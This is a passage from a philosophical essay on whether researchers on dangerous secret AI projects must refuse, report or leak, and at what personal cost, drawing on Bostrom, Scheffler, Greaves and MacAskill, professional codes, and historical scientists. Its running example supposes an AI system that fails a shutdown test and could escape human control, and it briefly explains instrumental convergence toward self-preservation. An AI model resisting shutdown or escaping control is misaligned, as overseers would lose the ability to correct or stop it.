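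The unilateralist's curse matters much less for refusal. If Judit wrongly declines the post, colleagues who disagree can carry on without her. The exception is a scientist so hard to replace that the project would stop without them, as may have been true of Jafar in Iraq. Bostrom and colleagues treat one person's power to spoil a project as a version of the same problem.

They suggest several remedies. People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, although a secret project may forbid even that. If they can't talk, each can require a larger benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, the benefit must appear about half as large as a typical error in estimating it if two people could act, and as large as a typical error if four could. More simply, Judit can imagine that everyone else who could publish has considered it and decided not to, and then ask whether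 she still thinks she is right.

People can also defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote while keeping their own opinion. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until participants at a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines. If no vote is possible, a person can choose to act only if she thinks most of the others would agree.

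For Judit, the best of these remedies is usually to report to an inspector, who can hear from other insiders before deciding. Imagining how her colleagues would vote is less reliable, because those who thought the project too dangerous may already have left.

Bostrom and colleagues use Rotblat as an example of someone acting alone, and say he set off Britain's bomb project by telling his colleagues about the chain reaction when war broke out. He had at first resolved to tell nobody. Their account probably gives him too much credit, because Frisch and Peierls's memorandum did more to persuade officials. Still, a fear he could not check was enough to make him share an idea he could never take back, whereas he later wanted near certainty before he would resign.

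### When fear keeps everyone quiet

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study would presumably have voted against leaking it, so if he had followed the advice to defer to them, the public might never have seen it. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, and that an imaginary vote could include outsiders. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly support their principle.

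They also accept that deferring makes things worse if something else already discourages people from acting alone. Fear of prison does that. Suppose publishing would do more good than harm, and each of the 100 insiders has a 60% chance of realising this. If they had nothing to fear, somebody would almost certainly publish. If only one in a hundred of those who realise it would risk prison, each person's chance of publishing falls to 0.6%, and the chance that anybody does is 1 − 0.994^100, or 45%. The same fear would cut the chance of a mistaken publication in the earlier example from 99% to about 5%. So a frightened group makes fewer harmful disclosures but may also fail to make a needed one.

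How much Judit should defer to her colleagues' silence therefore depends on why they are silent. If they could speak safely and none of them has, they probably disagree with her, and she should be more cautious. In the closed state they would be silent whatever they thought, so she can learn almost nothing from their silence.

### Investigating first, and honest ignorance

Before doing something irreversible, Judit usually has a duty to find out more. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of danger. With the figures in the table, publishing now would do 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 200 = 50 units of good on average. Suppose also that she could learn the truth within a month, and that the delay would do others 60 units of harm if the danger is real. Waiting would then do 0.5 × (300 − 60) = 120 units of good on average, so she should wait. But if the delay would do 250 units of harm, because the system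 is about to go into service, waiting would do only 25 units of good, and she should publish now.

She can start by asking whether anyone has repeated the shutdown test, whether the result has a harmless explanation, and what evidence would change her mind. In the democracy, she could take these questions to the safety team. In the closed state, a researcher who asks about other people's work may look like a spy. Even in a democracy, as Rotblat's case shows, a small breach of the rules can lend support to a false accusation. If asking questions is as dangerous for her as refusing, she can't have much of a duty to ask them before she refuses.

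People who think a project is safe also have a duty to investigate. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their other aims. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. That doesn't prove reading about them would make these experts worry, since people tend to study what already worries them. But a researcher who dismisses the danger without having read the arguments has skipped a very easy way to investigate it.

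Honest ignorance is a good excuse for someone who had no reason to suspect anything, or who suspected something but could not find out more. A programmer who writes what seems to be ordinary hospital software isn't to blame if a ministry secretly uses it to train a weapon. A researcher has a much weaker excuse if she deletes a colleague's warning unread so that she can later say she didn't know.

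Rotblat is a harder case because he doubted for most of a year that his work was necessary. He couldn't inspect German laboratories, so he had some excuse for not knowing that Germany had given up on building a bomb. But a person with doubts like his has good reason to keep asking people who might know.

A researcher who acts on a mistaken fear can also appeal to honest ignorance. If Judit declines the post and the system turns out to be safe, hardly anyone has a complaint against her. If she publishes the plans but the safety team had fixed the fault months earlier, her blame depends largely on whether she could safely have asked them. If she could have and didn't, she was reckless whether or not the fault had been fixed.

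## Does the duty grow with the number of people at risk?

In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), J. O. Urmson complained that moral theories sorted acts into at most three kinds: duties, wrongs, and permitted acts with no particular merit. He thought this left out the doctor who volunteers to treat people in a city struck by plague and the soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Pybus's reply, also called *Saints and Heroes*, explains that Urmson's saints go far beyond duty where inclination or self-interest would stop most people, and his heroes do so where fear would. The doctor may feel bound to go, but nobody else could tell him it was his duty, and no officer could decently order the soldier onto the grenade.

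The soldier who throws himself on a grenade saves a handful of comrades. If the grenade could kill a billion people, it is less obvious that he would be free to refuse. Judit faces a similar choice if exposing the project would get her killed.

### Scheffler's multiplier

Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, makes the answer depend on the numbers. With M again as the weight a person may give her own interests, she may decline a sacrifice unless

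expected benefit to others > M × cost to her.

(Strictly, Scheffler compares whole outcomes, so her own loss comes off the benefit first. That makes almost no difference when the numbers are large.)

Suppose Judit would certainly die if she exposed the program, and exposing it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a billion people. On average, exposure would save 1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000 lives and lose one. She then has a duty to expose the program if M is below 10,000. If M is ten, the figure used earlier, she must expose it and die whenever the chance of success is better than 1 in 100 million.

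Scheffler left the size of the multiplier M open, so Judit could try to protect her life by setting it at 10,000 or more. But the same M applies to small losses, so a value that large would also let her ignore almost everybody in need. She could refuse to give up one hour of her life to save a year of a stranger's, because a year has only 8,760 hours.

The multiplier also limits only her own duty, not other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a third person can save either you or two strangers, your permission to favour yourself gives him no reason to choose you. Suppose Judit has sent her evidence to a foreign journalist and then begs him not to publish, because the security service would trace it to her. Her permission to favour herself gives him no reason to agree. If he should hold back, it must be for another reason, such as his promise to her or a duty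 not to bring about her death.

### Letting the multiplier rise

The multiplier, M, could be small for small losses and much larger for grave ones. The encyclopedia's figures were five for a headache and twenty or thirty for a life. These are far too low to help Judit, who needs M to be at least 10,000 for her life. But someone could hold that M is 10 for an hour, 100 for a career and 10,000 for a life, which would avoid the absurd result about the stranger's year.

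It is harder to say how a rising multiplier should apply to risks. Suppose exposing the program carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the state will kill the researcher. One method gives her death a multiplier of 10,000 and then multiplies by the chance of it, so she may stay silent unless speaking would save more than ten lives (10,000 ÷ 1,000). A second method treats the risk itself as a small loss with a multiplier of 10, so she must speak if that would save more than a hundredth of a life (10 ÷ 1,000). These thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. People accept small risks of death for minor conveniences, which suggests that the second method is closer to how they value their own safety. But if she has to take a risk like this every week, the second method could eventually require her to accept a very large total risk.

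The encyclopedia describes a partial remedy, which is to make the multiplier depend on what a person gives up over her whole life. A researcher who has already lost her career by refusing would then owe less when she decides whether to expose the program. The multiplier could also fall for someone who had repeatedly and wrongly favoured herself, much as Renata's silence raised what she owed. Both adjustments have limits. Judit must still save a drowning child if it would only dirty her clothes, no matter how much she has given up, and she never has to die to save two people, even if she has given up very little.

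A rising multiplier makes the duty to die rarer, but a large enough benefit can still create one. Even if the multiplier M were a million for sacrificing a life, Judit would have to give up hers if doing so had a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a billion people.

### Is there anything nobody can be asked to give?

An absolute cap on the sacrifice morality can require would protect the researcher however many people were at risk. Scheffler asks in a footnote whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, "no matter how high the stakes to others may be". He calls the question unavoidable for almost anyone who is neither an egoist nor a consequentialist, but leaves it open.

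One argument for a cap is that a person's life and body belong to her. If she had to give them up whenever others would gain slightly more, they would be no more hers than anyone else's. This is a good reason for some limit, but not obviously for an absolute one, because a house can belong to its owner even if the fire brigade may pull it down to save the town.

The absolute cap on required sacrifice is hardest to believe when success is certain. If Judit were sure to save a billion people by dying, few would say she may let them die. Anyone who thinks she must save them has given up that cap, and the remaining disagreement is about how large the benefit must be to require her death.

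A cap on what the duty can demand is also hard to set when death is only a risk. If the cap covers any risk of death, Judit need not cross a road to warn an inspector, because crossing carries some risk. If it covers only certain death, she is free to stay silent when the state is certain to kill her but may be obliged to speak when the chance is 99%. Anyone who sets the cap between these extremes needs a reason for putting it there. As Kagan insists, people who hold a moderate view have to explain both why morality doesn't require some sacrifices and why it does require others. An argument that excuses Judit from risking her life might, if it is too general, also excuse her from risking her salary.

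### The stakes principle

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important decisions people face today should depend mainly on their effects on the far future. In a 2019 draft, they assume that the expected number of future people is at least a quadrillion. If exposing the program gave Judit a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing human extinction, it would then save an expected 10 billion lives, and no multiplier anyone has seriously proposed would excuse her from doing it.

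The draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* argues that very high stakes tend to outweigh moral prohibitions and personal prerogatives, so people ought simply to do whatever is best. The revised version (2021) makes the more cautious claim that a person ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibitions stand in the way, and "the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor".

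The revised principle has some force for Judit in the democracy. Greaves and MacAskill are thinking of people in rich countries who could change careers, live more frugally or give to different charities. Declining the project or spending an afternoon with an inspector is a sacrifice of similar size. Leaking is different because it may both send her to prison and break a serious prohibition.

In the closed state, where exposing the program could endanger her life or her son's safety, the principle doesn't settle whether she must do it. Greaves and MacAskill don't seem to regard the loss of one life as "comparatively minor," even next to a billion, since they accept that a parent may always be permitted to save her own child, and in their draft they say the same of a person's own life. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper likewise applies the argument to actions that require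 little personal sacrifice. If "comparatively minor" meant minor relative to the stakes, the principle would mean little more than that people's prerogatives give way whenever something outweighs them.

The authors think that in wartime people may have to take significant risks with their lives. This suggests that Judit could have to accept some risk of death, even if she never has to accept certain death. But a country at war usually shares the danger among many people and honours those who face it. Judit would face it alone, and it would come from her own government.

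### Jones in the transmitter room

Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that the 2019 version of the principle is false, using a case devised by T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Most people think they should free him at once, however many viewers are watching.

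This counts against the principle only if letting the match continue would be the better outcome. Mogensen argues that it would be if there were enough viewers. It is better to spare a large crowd a slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, and better still to spare an even larger crowd a pain slightly milder than that. After enough steps, the harm is no worse than missing some football. If each step leads to a better outcome, the last outcome is better than the first. So the rescuers ought not to do what is best, even though a huge amount of good can be at stake.

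Mogensen rejects the obvious reply that the same steps would prove that the rescuers should leave Jones where he is. He argues that judgments about what people may do aren't always transitive. For example, a person may spend the afternoon on video games instead of risking her life to save somebody, and she may break a lunch date to attempt the rescue, but it doesn't follow that she may break the lunch date to play video games.

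This case remains a counterexample to the principle even with the proviso about minor prerogatives, since the rescuers lose nothing whichever choice they make. But Mogensen doubts that the case settles whether people should put the far future first. Applying it there would mean treating a tiny chance of a great benefit as a trivial benefit, like an hour of football. He thinks nobody should take that view seriously, because a government would then have to cure one dying patient instead of vaccinating the whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions of lives.

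Mogensen's central question is whether we owe anything to future people who would not exist if we had chosen differently. Judit cannot excuse herself on these grounds, because the billion people in her example are already alive.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the revised principle is so modest that it is hard to deny. He imagines choosing between a button that sends a robot to save a drowning stranger and a button that supports the arts. Some people may think it permissible to choose the arts, but that choice would be plainly indecent if the first button instead prevented a genocide. So the permission to pursue one's own projects weakens as more lives are at stake. Chappell was answering Unruh, who believes that the duty to help others is inherently limited and that protecting the future is only one of many ways to fulfil it.

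Chappell is convincing about the buttons, but pressing either one requires no sacrifice. His example shows that the number of people at stake can outweigh a preference for the arts, but it leaves open whether that number can oblige anyone to die.

### Do small risks add up against one life?

Judit could accept that numbers matter and still deny that a small gain in safety for each of a billion people adds up to a reason for her to die. Curran (2022) develops this kind of argument in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*. In her main example, a philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research. The research would reduce the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. On average it would save 50 lives, 40 more than the treatment.

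Curran argues that anyone who would rescue Jones has strong reason to choose the ten patients. To decide whether a smaller harm counts against a larger one, she asks whether a person could permissibly let someone else suffer the larger harm to avoid suffering the smaller one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a dangerous road, and he is obliged to cross despite a tiny risk of being hit. By this test, his risk doesn't count against the child's death, and neither do the same small risks to any number of other people.

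In Judit's case, each of a billion people would become safer by 1 in 100,000. That is roughly the risk of driving 5,000 miles, by the figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. If a stranger could save Judit's life by taking that risk, he would probably have to take it. So by Curran's test, his interest in avoiding the risk doesn't count against her life. The same is true of the other strangers, so she has no duty to die for them.

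Curran also considers how many people will actually die, which a critic could say this argument ignores by looking only at each person's chances. If each of the billion faced a separate 1 in 100,000 risk, about 10,000 would almost certainly die, and Judit would be weighing her life against 10,000 others. But the risks from her system are linked, so either a billion people die or nobody does, and it is 99.999% certain that her death would save no one. Curran concludes that each person's claim must be heavily discounted before anyone compares it with the claim of someone who is sure to die.

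This implies, strangely, that Judit might have to die to stop a machine that was sure to kill 10,000 people, but not to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance that a machine would kill a billion, though the expected number of deaths is the same. When expected deaths are equal, her duty to prevent a disaster is weaker if it would strike more people at once.

A larger difficulty appears when many people face the same choice. Suppose that over many years, 100,000 insiders each know of a separate danger like Judit's, and each could remove it only by dying. If they all stay silent, the chance that at least one of these dangers kills a billion people is

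1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 = 63%.

On average, the researchers' silence saves 100,000 lives and loses a billion. In their draft, Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar problem for anyone who ignores small benefits. That person must say that society ought to protect the long-run future even though no individual member of society has to.

That is less absurd than it sounds when the individual would have to die. A society that needs 100,000 warnings can protect the people who give them, which would save far more lives than waiting for volunteers to die. Governments have to add up small risks when they pay for vaccines or flood defences, and Curran admits that her conclusion may seem to count against such precautions. She expects some readers to reject the view about Jones instead for this reason. She suggests that perhaps no theory can both stop many trivial harms from outweighing the harm to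 one person and let people prepare for catastrophes. Her argument is much more persuasive as an explanation of why a billion slightly endangered people can't demand Judit's life than as advice on how to spend public money.

### Can one researcher change the outcome?

Greaves and MacAskill suspect that ordinary intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable, but they are less sure that their argument holds for individuals than for societies. If $1 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a person who gave $10,000 would reduce it by 1 in 10 billion. Hardly any everyday decision depends on odds that small, but people sensibly wear seat belts to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Judit's figure of 1 in 100,000 is ten times as large, so she can't dismiss it as too small to matter, though she can ask where it came from.

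Exposing a dangerous project saves lives only if several conditions hold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the project would kill a billion people, a 1% chance that a researcher's disclosure would make the government stop it, and a 10% chance that no rival would then build the same system. The chance that her disclosure prevents the deaths is then 1 in 100,000, which gives an expected benefit of 10,000 lives. If the chance that no rival builds the system is only 0.1%, the expected benefit falls to 100 lives. So the size of the danger can be a poor guide to how much one person could achieve by exposing it, even if she has judged the likelihood of the danger correctly.

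Refusal usually achieves less than exposure because the project can hire a replacement. Judit's duty not to contribute doesn't depend on her changing the outcome, but an argument from the number of lives she would save does. That argument is strongest when many researchers might refuse together. Suppose the project would stop if 50 people refused, and the number of others who will refuse is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. There is then a 1 in 100 chance that exactly 49 others refuse, in which case Judit's refusal stops the project. With the same 1% danger and 10% chance that no rival steps in, her refusal would save 10,000 lives on average, as many as exposure would.

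If a researcher is sure that nobody else will refuse, or that hundreds will, her own refusal will almost certainly not change the outcome. Greaves and MacAskill compare cases like this to voting or fighting in a just war, where a person may be obliged to take part even though no particular stranger gains much from it. They acknowledge in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. The comparison with voting is even weaker for Judit in the closed state, because she could go to prison for refusing, a risk voters rarely face.

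### Required, best and blameworthy

Suppose M really is ten, so that Judit has a duty to die for her 1 in 100,000 chance. If she stayed silent, it would still be very odd to blame her the way we would blame a colleague in the democracy who wouldn't spend an afternoon with an inspector.

Some consequentialists can say that the researcher acts wrongly but shouldn't be blamed for failing to do what hardly anyone could bring themselves to do. That only excuses her, and people who find the demand excessive think she has done nothing that needs excusing.

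According to the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, a person can also make a moral mistake without doing anything wrong, by declining a sacrifice that the best reasons favour but that is too great to be required. Chappell similarly argues that good people want to know what is most worth doing, not only the minimum required of them. On either view, Judit could have overwhelming reason to speak and still break no duty by staying silent.

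This also explains why Urmson's doctor may think he has to go to the plague city although nobody could reproach him for staying at home. Pybus, one of Urmson's critics, rejects the idea of a separate, higher morality for heroes. She has a point, because if courage is good in a doctor, it is good in other people too. But Judit can agree that everyone should try to be brave without agreeing that everyone who stays silent to save her own life does wrong.

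How well Harman's description fits depends on the odds. If Judit would certainly die and almost certainly save nobody, it seems right that others may hope she speaks but may not demand it. If she had an even chance of saving a billion people, it would be very hard to defend her silence as permissible, though her fear of dying would still be a considerable excuse. Between these cases, the duty probably grows with the number of people at risk, but nobody has found a multiplier that gives believable answers both when she would lose an hour of her time and when she would lose her life.

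## Do professional codes, pledges and oaths raise the duty?

Urmson's doctor would have been obliged to go to the plague city if its fever hospital had already employed him. Running into a burning house is heroic for a passer-by but part of a firefighter's job. Firefighters accepted the danger in advance, they have training and equipment that reduce it, and neighbours stay outside because they rely on firefighters to go in. Even so, the duty has limits. Fire services commonly tell crews to take large risks for people they can still save, but none for a building that is already lost.

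The American Medical Association's code obliges physicians to provide urgent care in a disaster, even at greater than usual risk to their own lives. If AI researchers had accepted a similar duty, exposing a dangerous program could be part of Judit's job, and the threat to her career would be a weaker reason to keep quiet. But nobody needs a licence or an oath to train an AI model, and many researchers have promised only what is in their contracts.

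### What three codes require

Some researchers belong to associations with codes of ethics. The table compares the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the 2020 code of the engineering association IEEE, and the 2019 code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE).

| Code | Reporting danger | Refusing work | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Required: report signs of risks that might cause harm. Advised: consider whistleblowing if leaders do nothing | Advised: let your own ethical judgment decide whether to take an assignment | No limit given; anyone who breaks a rule for ethical reasons must accept responsibility |
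| IEEE | Required: promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | Nothing specific | No limit given; members must not retaliate against people who report breaches of the code |
| NSPE | Required: if overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Required: withdraw if the employer insists on plans that break engineering standards | Not mentioned |

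The NSPE code is the strictest, but its rule on withdrawing would help Judit least because the rule depends on engineering standards, and there may be none for a system that could escape human control. Its rule on reporting fits her better. If her managers overruled her about the shutdown test, she would have to notify an appropriate authority, which on a classified project probably means an inspector with clearance.

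None of the codes clearly tells a researcher to go to the press. Under the ACM code, members who find evidence of wrongdoing in confidential material should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. The NSPE code has two rules on confidentiality, and only one has an exception for disclosures that the law or the code requires, so an engineer and her employer could each quote the rule that suits them.

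Engineers can also take NSPE's *Engineers Creed* (2021), a more sweeping pledge to place public welfare "above all other considerations". Read literally, this would require an engineer to die for a small public benefit, which hardly anyone who recites it can intend. The creed also puts the profession's honour before "personal advantage", which is easier to apply because the phrase covers a bonus but not staying out of prison.

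The associations have little power over members who ignore their codes. Don Gotterbarn, who helped to write the ACM code, told Xconomy (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018) that the ACM had disciplined or expelled a few members under its previous code. It now prefers to talk to members who break the code. The ACM's penalties are much weaker than what an employer can do to a researcher who follows the code.

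### Eighteen physicists refuse together

In 1956 West Germany's new defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, wanted nuclear weapons for the army. That November a group of physicists who advised the government on nuclear energy wrote to him that none of them would help to make such weapons. Nobody had asked for their help, but they wanted to refuse early because turning down a later request might make them look like traitors. When they met Strauss in January 1957, he berated them and threatened them with the law on treason, and several of them thought afterwards that they had done enough.

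On 5 April the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a development of artillery. A week later, eighteen scientists, including Heisenberg, von Weizsäcker, Hahn, Laue and Strassmann, published a declaration, which the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* gives in English. They wrote that each tactical weapon was about as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, and that West Germany would be safer without nuclear weapons of any kind. All eighteen refused to take part in producing, testing or using such weapons.

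Strauss called the declaration reckless, and Adenauer objected that it concerned foreign policy, not science. But Adenauer faced an election in September and wanted to end the dispute. He met five of the signers on 17 April, and the government announced that it would not produce nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the physicists for help.

Acting together probably made each signer safer. Suppose a government is willing to prosecute two scientists for a protest, and prosecution would lower a person's well-being by 60 units. A lone protester would certainly lose 60. If eighteen protest and the government picks two at random, each expects to lose 60 × 2 ÷ 18, or about 7 units. That is below the limit of 10 used earlier for a bystander, so a person might have a duty to sign a joint declaration even if she had none to protest alone. The organisers would face a larger risk, since a government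 rarely picks at random. The eighteen signers were also hard to punish because the government needed many of them for its reactor program.

Numbers alone would not have protected the eighteen physicists. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, compares them with seven Göttingen professors who protested in 1837 when the new king of Hanover set aside a constitution they had sworn to uphold. All seven lost their posts, and three had to leave the country. The physicists had nothing similar to fear, because they lived in a democracy that protected their right to speak, and several were world famous.

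The physicists may even have gained by signing. Lorenz points out that the declaration added to their prestige and promoted civilian nuclear energy, on which many of their careers depended. He thinks it is clearly an exaggeration to say they kept Germany from becoming a nuclear power, and that they influenced the government for a few months at most. West German troops soon began training with nuclear weapons that stayed under American control. By 1961 von Weizsäcker himself was speaking of the declaration's failure, according to Greschat (2000). But the physicists achieved their narrower aim of not having to build a bomb.

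In the democracy, Judit could copy their timing by signing a joint refusal before anyone assigns her to the project. In the closed state, collecting signatures could be more dangerous than refusing alone, as the court-martial of the German officer Klaus Hornig suggests.

### Rotblat's oath and the autonomous weapons pledge

Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, proposed a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists in his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture. He thought it would be most valuable at the start of a career and recommended a pledge written by American students. The students promised not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment", and acknowledged that the demands on them might be great.

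Unlike the three codes, the students' pledge includes a warning that keeping it may be hard. Rotblat, who wanted whistleblowing to become part of a scientist's ethos, was franker and mentioned Vanunu's imprisonment as an example of how severe the consequences could be. But the pledge would not cover Judit's project if her managers are merely reckless, because they do not intend to harm anybody.

The 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision, is narrower. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) counts 150 companies and organisations and more than 2,400 individuals, from 90 countries. In the text DV Hardware reprinted, the signers said they were holding themselves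 to a high standard because laws against these weapons did not yet exist.

Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed individually. After Google made its classified agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, Turner, who resigned over it, asked how anyone who had signed the pledge could remain. He thought signatories had three honest options: explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, renounce it and give reasons, or quit.

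One could object that Google agreed to supply general-purpose AI, and that failing to forbid a use is not the same as supporting it. Turner answers that Google gave up its power to restrict how the military uses its models, while knowing that the military wants autonomous weapons. Its staff then kept improving those models. He says the contract's language about such weapons is not binding.

This argument is strong against Dean, who helped to lead the development of Google's Gemini models. It is weaker against a signer who studies proteins at Google, unless any job there counts as support. People who signed in 2018 could hardly have had today's general-purpose models in mind, so they can reasonably disagree about what they promised, which is a good reason to ask them to explain before asking them to resign.

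Renouncing the pledge is honest, but it may not end the signer's duty. A person who promises to repay a loan can't cancel the promise by announcing that she has changed her mind. No particular person can release the signers of a public pledge, and other people may have signed, or joined DeepMind, because of it. Those people could still complain that a signer who renounced it had let them down.

In August, Turner added a note that Dean had left Google. He credited Dean with honouring the pledge, though there was no public evidence that Dean had left because of the Pentagon agreement.

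### How much can a promise add?

A promise plausibly raises the sacrifice a person must make, for some of the same reasons that a firefighter's job does. The researcher chose to make the promise, and others may have relied on it. It may also have improved her reputation, which weakens her complaint when keeping it requires a large sacrifice. Turner adds that every broken pledge makes the next one less credible. If a signer stays silent, governments and employers learn that they can ignore other researchers' promises too.

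But the people who signed the 2018 pledge did not promise to go to prison. Firefighters know the dangers of fire when they take the job, while a researcher who signed at an AI conference in Stockholm could foresee only losing a contract or perhaps a job. It seems fair to hold her to losses of about that size. Suppose a promise to report dangers raised the loss Judit must accept from 10 units of well-being, her limit as a bystander, to 20. In the earlier example, testifying would lower her well-being by 15 units and leaking by 60, so she would have to testify but not leak.

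Professional codes are also vaguer than most promises. The people who revised the ACM code described it in Communications of the ACM as reflecting the profession's conscience and clarifying what the profession should strive to be, and a researcher can fall short of that ideal without breaking a promise.

Judit's secrecy agreement is also a promise, and unlike a code of ethics, it is usually backed by criminal law. Delmas argues that a promise to hide a serious crime has little force, but this weakens Judit's agreement only if the project is criminal or close to it. She can refuse to take part without revealing secrets, so a pledge more clearly strengthens her duty to refuse than her duty to expose the project.

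Another objection is that professions ask their members to take risks without protecting them. In 1972 BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, dismissed three engineers who had told a board member their worries about its automatic train controls. That October a control fault sent a train off the end of the track. The IEEE later asked a court to treat the duty to protect the public as part of every engineer's contract, but the three settled before any trial, after years of dealing with the consequences of their dismissal. Barry and Øverland's reasoning about compensation implies that an association could fairly ask more of its members if it bore some of their losses.

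### Do oaths change what people do?

There is little evidence on whether professional codes change what people do, and none of it comes from experiments on people who risked a career. In 2018 Andrew McNamara and colleagues asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers what they would do in 11 ethical dilemmas. Those who had first seen the ACM code of ethics answered much like those who had not. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, and reading a code once is different from training under it for years.

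Research on honesty oaths has had mixed results. A 2012 paper reported that people were more truthful if they signed a declaration before filling in a form instead of afterwards. The same researchers later failed to repeat the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of fabricated data. A much larger and better experiment, by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, tested 21 oaths on about 21,500 people playing a game in which they could evade tax. Ten of the oaths increased honest payment, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that well-worded oaths can matter when small sums are at stake, but we can infer little from it about what a researcher would do if the security service threatened her.

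Historical cases involve higher stakes but provide weaker evidence about whether oaths change behavior. The seven Göttingen professors gave up their posts rather than abandon their oath, but most of their colleagues had sworn the same oath and kept quiet. The seven may have been unusually principled people who would have protested without the oath.

Codes may do more good by making refusal easier. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who said the ACM code had shown them what to say if a boss "again" asked for something unethical. This is one anecdote, but it is believable, because an employee who can cite a published rule doesn't have to present her objection as a personal quarrel.

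### When the state writes the code

A government that controls a profession can decide what that profession's ethics mean. From 1971, new doctors in the Soviet Union swore to follow communist morality and to remember their responsibility to the Soviet state. A doctor who refused an order to confine a healthy dissident in a psychiatric hospital could appeal to the ordinary ethics of medicine, but officials could accuse her of breaking her oath.

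Judit would agree with much of China's published norms for AI, which a committee set up by the science ministry issued in September 2021. Under the norms, AI should remain under human control, people should be able to halt a system at any time, and researchers should not do AI research that violates ethics. Under rules that took effect in December 2023, institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research must have ethics committees. Outside experts must also review some projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health.

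If the closed state had norms like these, Judit could ask whether anyone had tested the shutdown command as they require. That would be safer than saying the project was wrong, because she would be asking officials to follow their own policy. But the norms don't establish a protected right to refuse, and they forbid uses of AI that endanger national security. The ministry that assigned her to the project could decide that she was endangering national security.

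If the ministry required every researcher to sign the norms, a researcher who signed would also not have promised freely. Signing would then add little to what she must sacrifice, though she would still have her original duty not to contribute to the project.

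## How should scientists who served coercive regimes be judged?

Suppose Judit works on the closed state's system for six years, and then the regime falls. Her judges have to decide whether what she did was wrong, how far she is to blame for it, and what should happen to her now. The answer to one question may not settle the others. A court may free a guilty scientist because he shows it where the regime buried its victims, but he is just as much to blame for helping to kill them. A laboratory may not blame a scientist who gave in to terrible threats, but still decline to hire her because it doubts that she would resist the next threat.

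The amount of proof needed also depends on the consequence. A court should be almost certain before it imprisons a scientist, because prison takes away something she has a right to. Nobody has a right to a medal or a building named after them, so a university can withhold those honors on weaker evidence.

Wrongdoers often believe they did right. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports on a talk by the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who read the records of the German doctors tried at Nuremberg for experiments on prisoners. Almost none admitted doing wrong. Perhaps their most powerful argument was that sacrificing 30 or 40 men in typhus research could save 10,000 lives in a month. If the doctors believed this, they might be slightly less to blame, but the experiments were just as wrong.

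Blame depends largely on the six questions in the table. Wernher von Braun directed the engineering of Germany's V-2 missile. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, led Unit 731, which developed biological weapons in occupied Manchuria and experimented on prisoners. Ken Alibek was second in command of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that Pasechnik defected from.

| Question | Von Braun | Ishii | Alibek |
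|---|---|---|---|
| How did he enter? | Took army money for rockets in 1932; joined the Nazi party and later the SS when asked | Pressed the army to create the program | Recruited at 25 for secret work that nobody explained |
| What did he know? | Saw the prisoners and their living quarters | Everything | Learned at the start that a treaty banned such weapons |
| How real was the threat? | Slight at first, serious by 1944 | None known | Superiors blocked his transfer; later, police watched him |
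| Did he show initiative? | Chose prisoners for a new workshop | Yes, throughout | Developed stronger weapons and rose quickly |
| Did he reduce harm? | Tried to help one prisoner | No | Hardly, until he left and informed on the program |
| Was he truthful afterwards? | Mostly not | Only in return for immunity | Largely, in return for refuge |

If a scientist lied in 1950 about a choice he made in 1943, the lie doesn't make that choice any worse. But it further wrongs the victims, and it can be evidence that he never much minded what he did.

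### Von Braun and the prisoners

From 1943, prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built Wernher von Braun's V-2 rockets in an underground factory, and thousands of them died. Von Braun's defenders say he was trapped. In *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis*, Neufeld accepts this only for the end of the war. He thinks von Braun could probably have found an excuse not to join the SS in 1940, but went along because he had no convictions that would have made him refuse.

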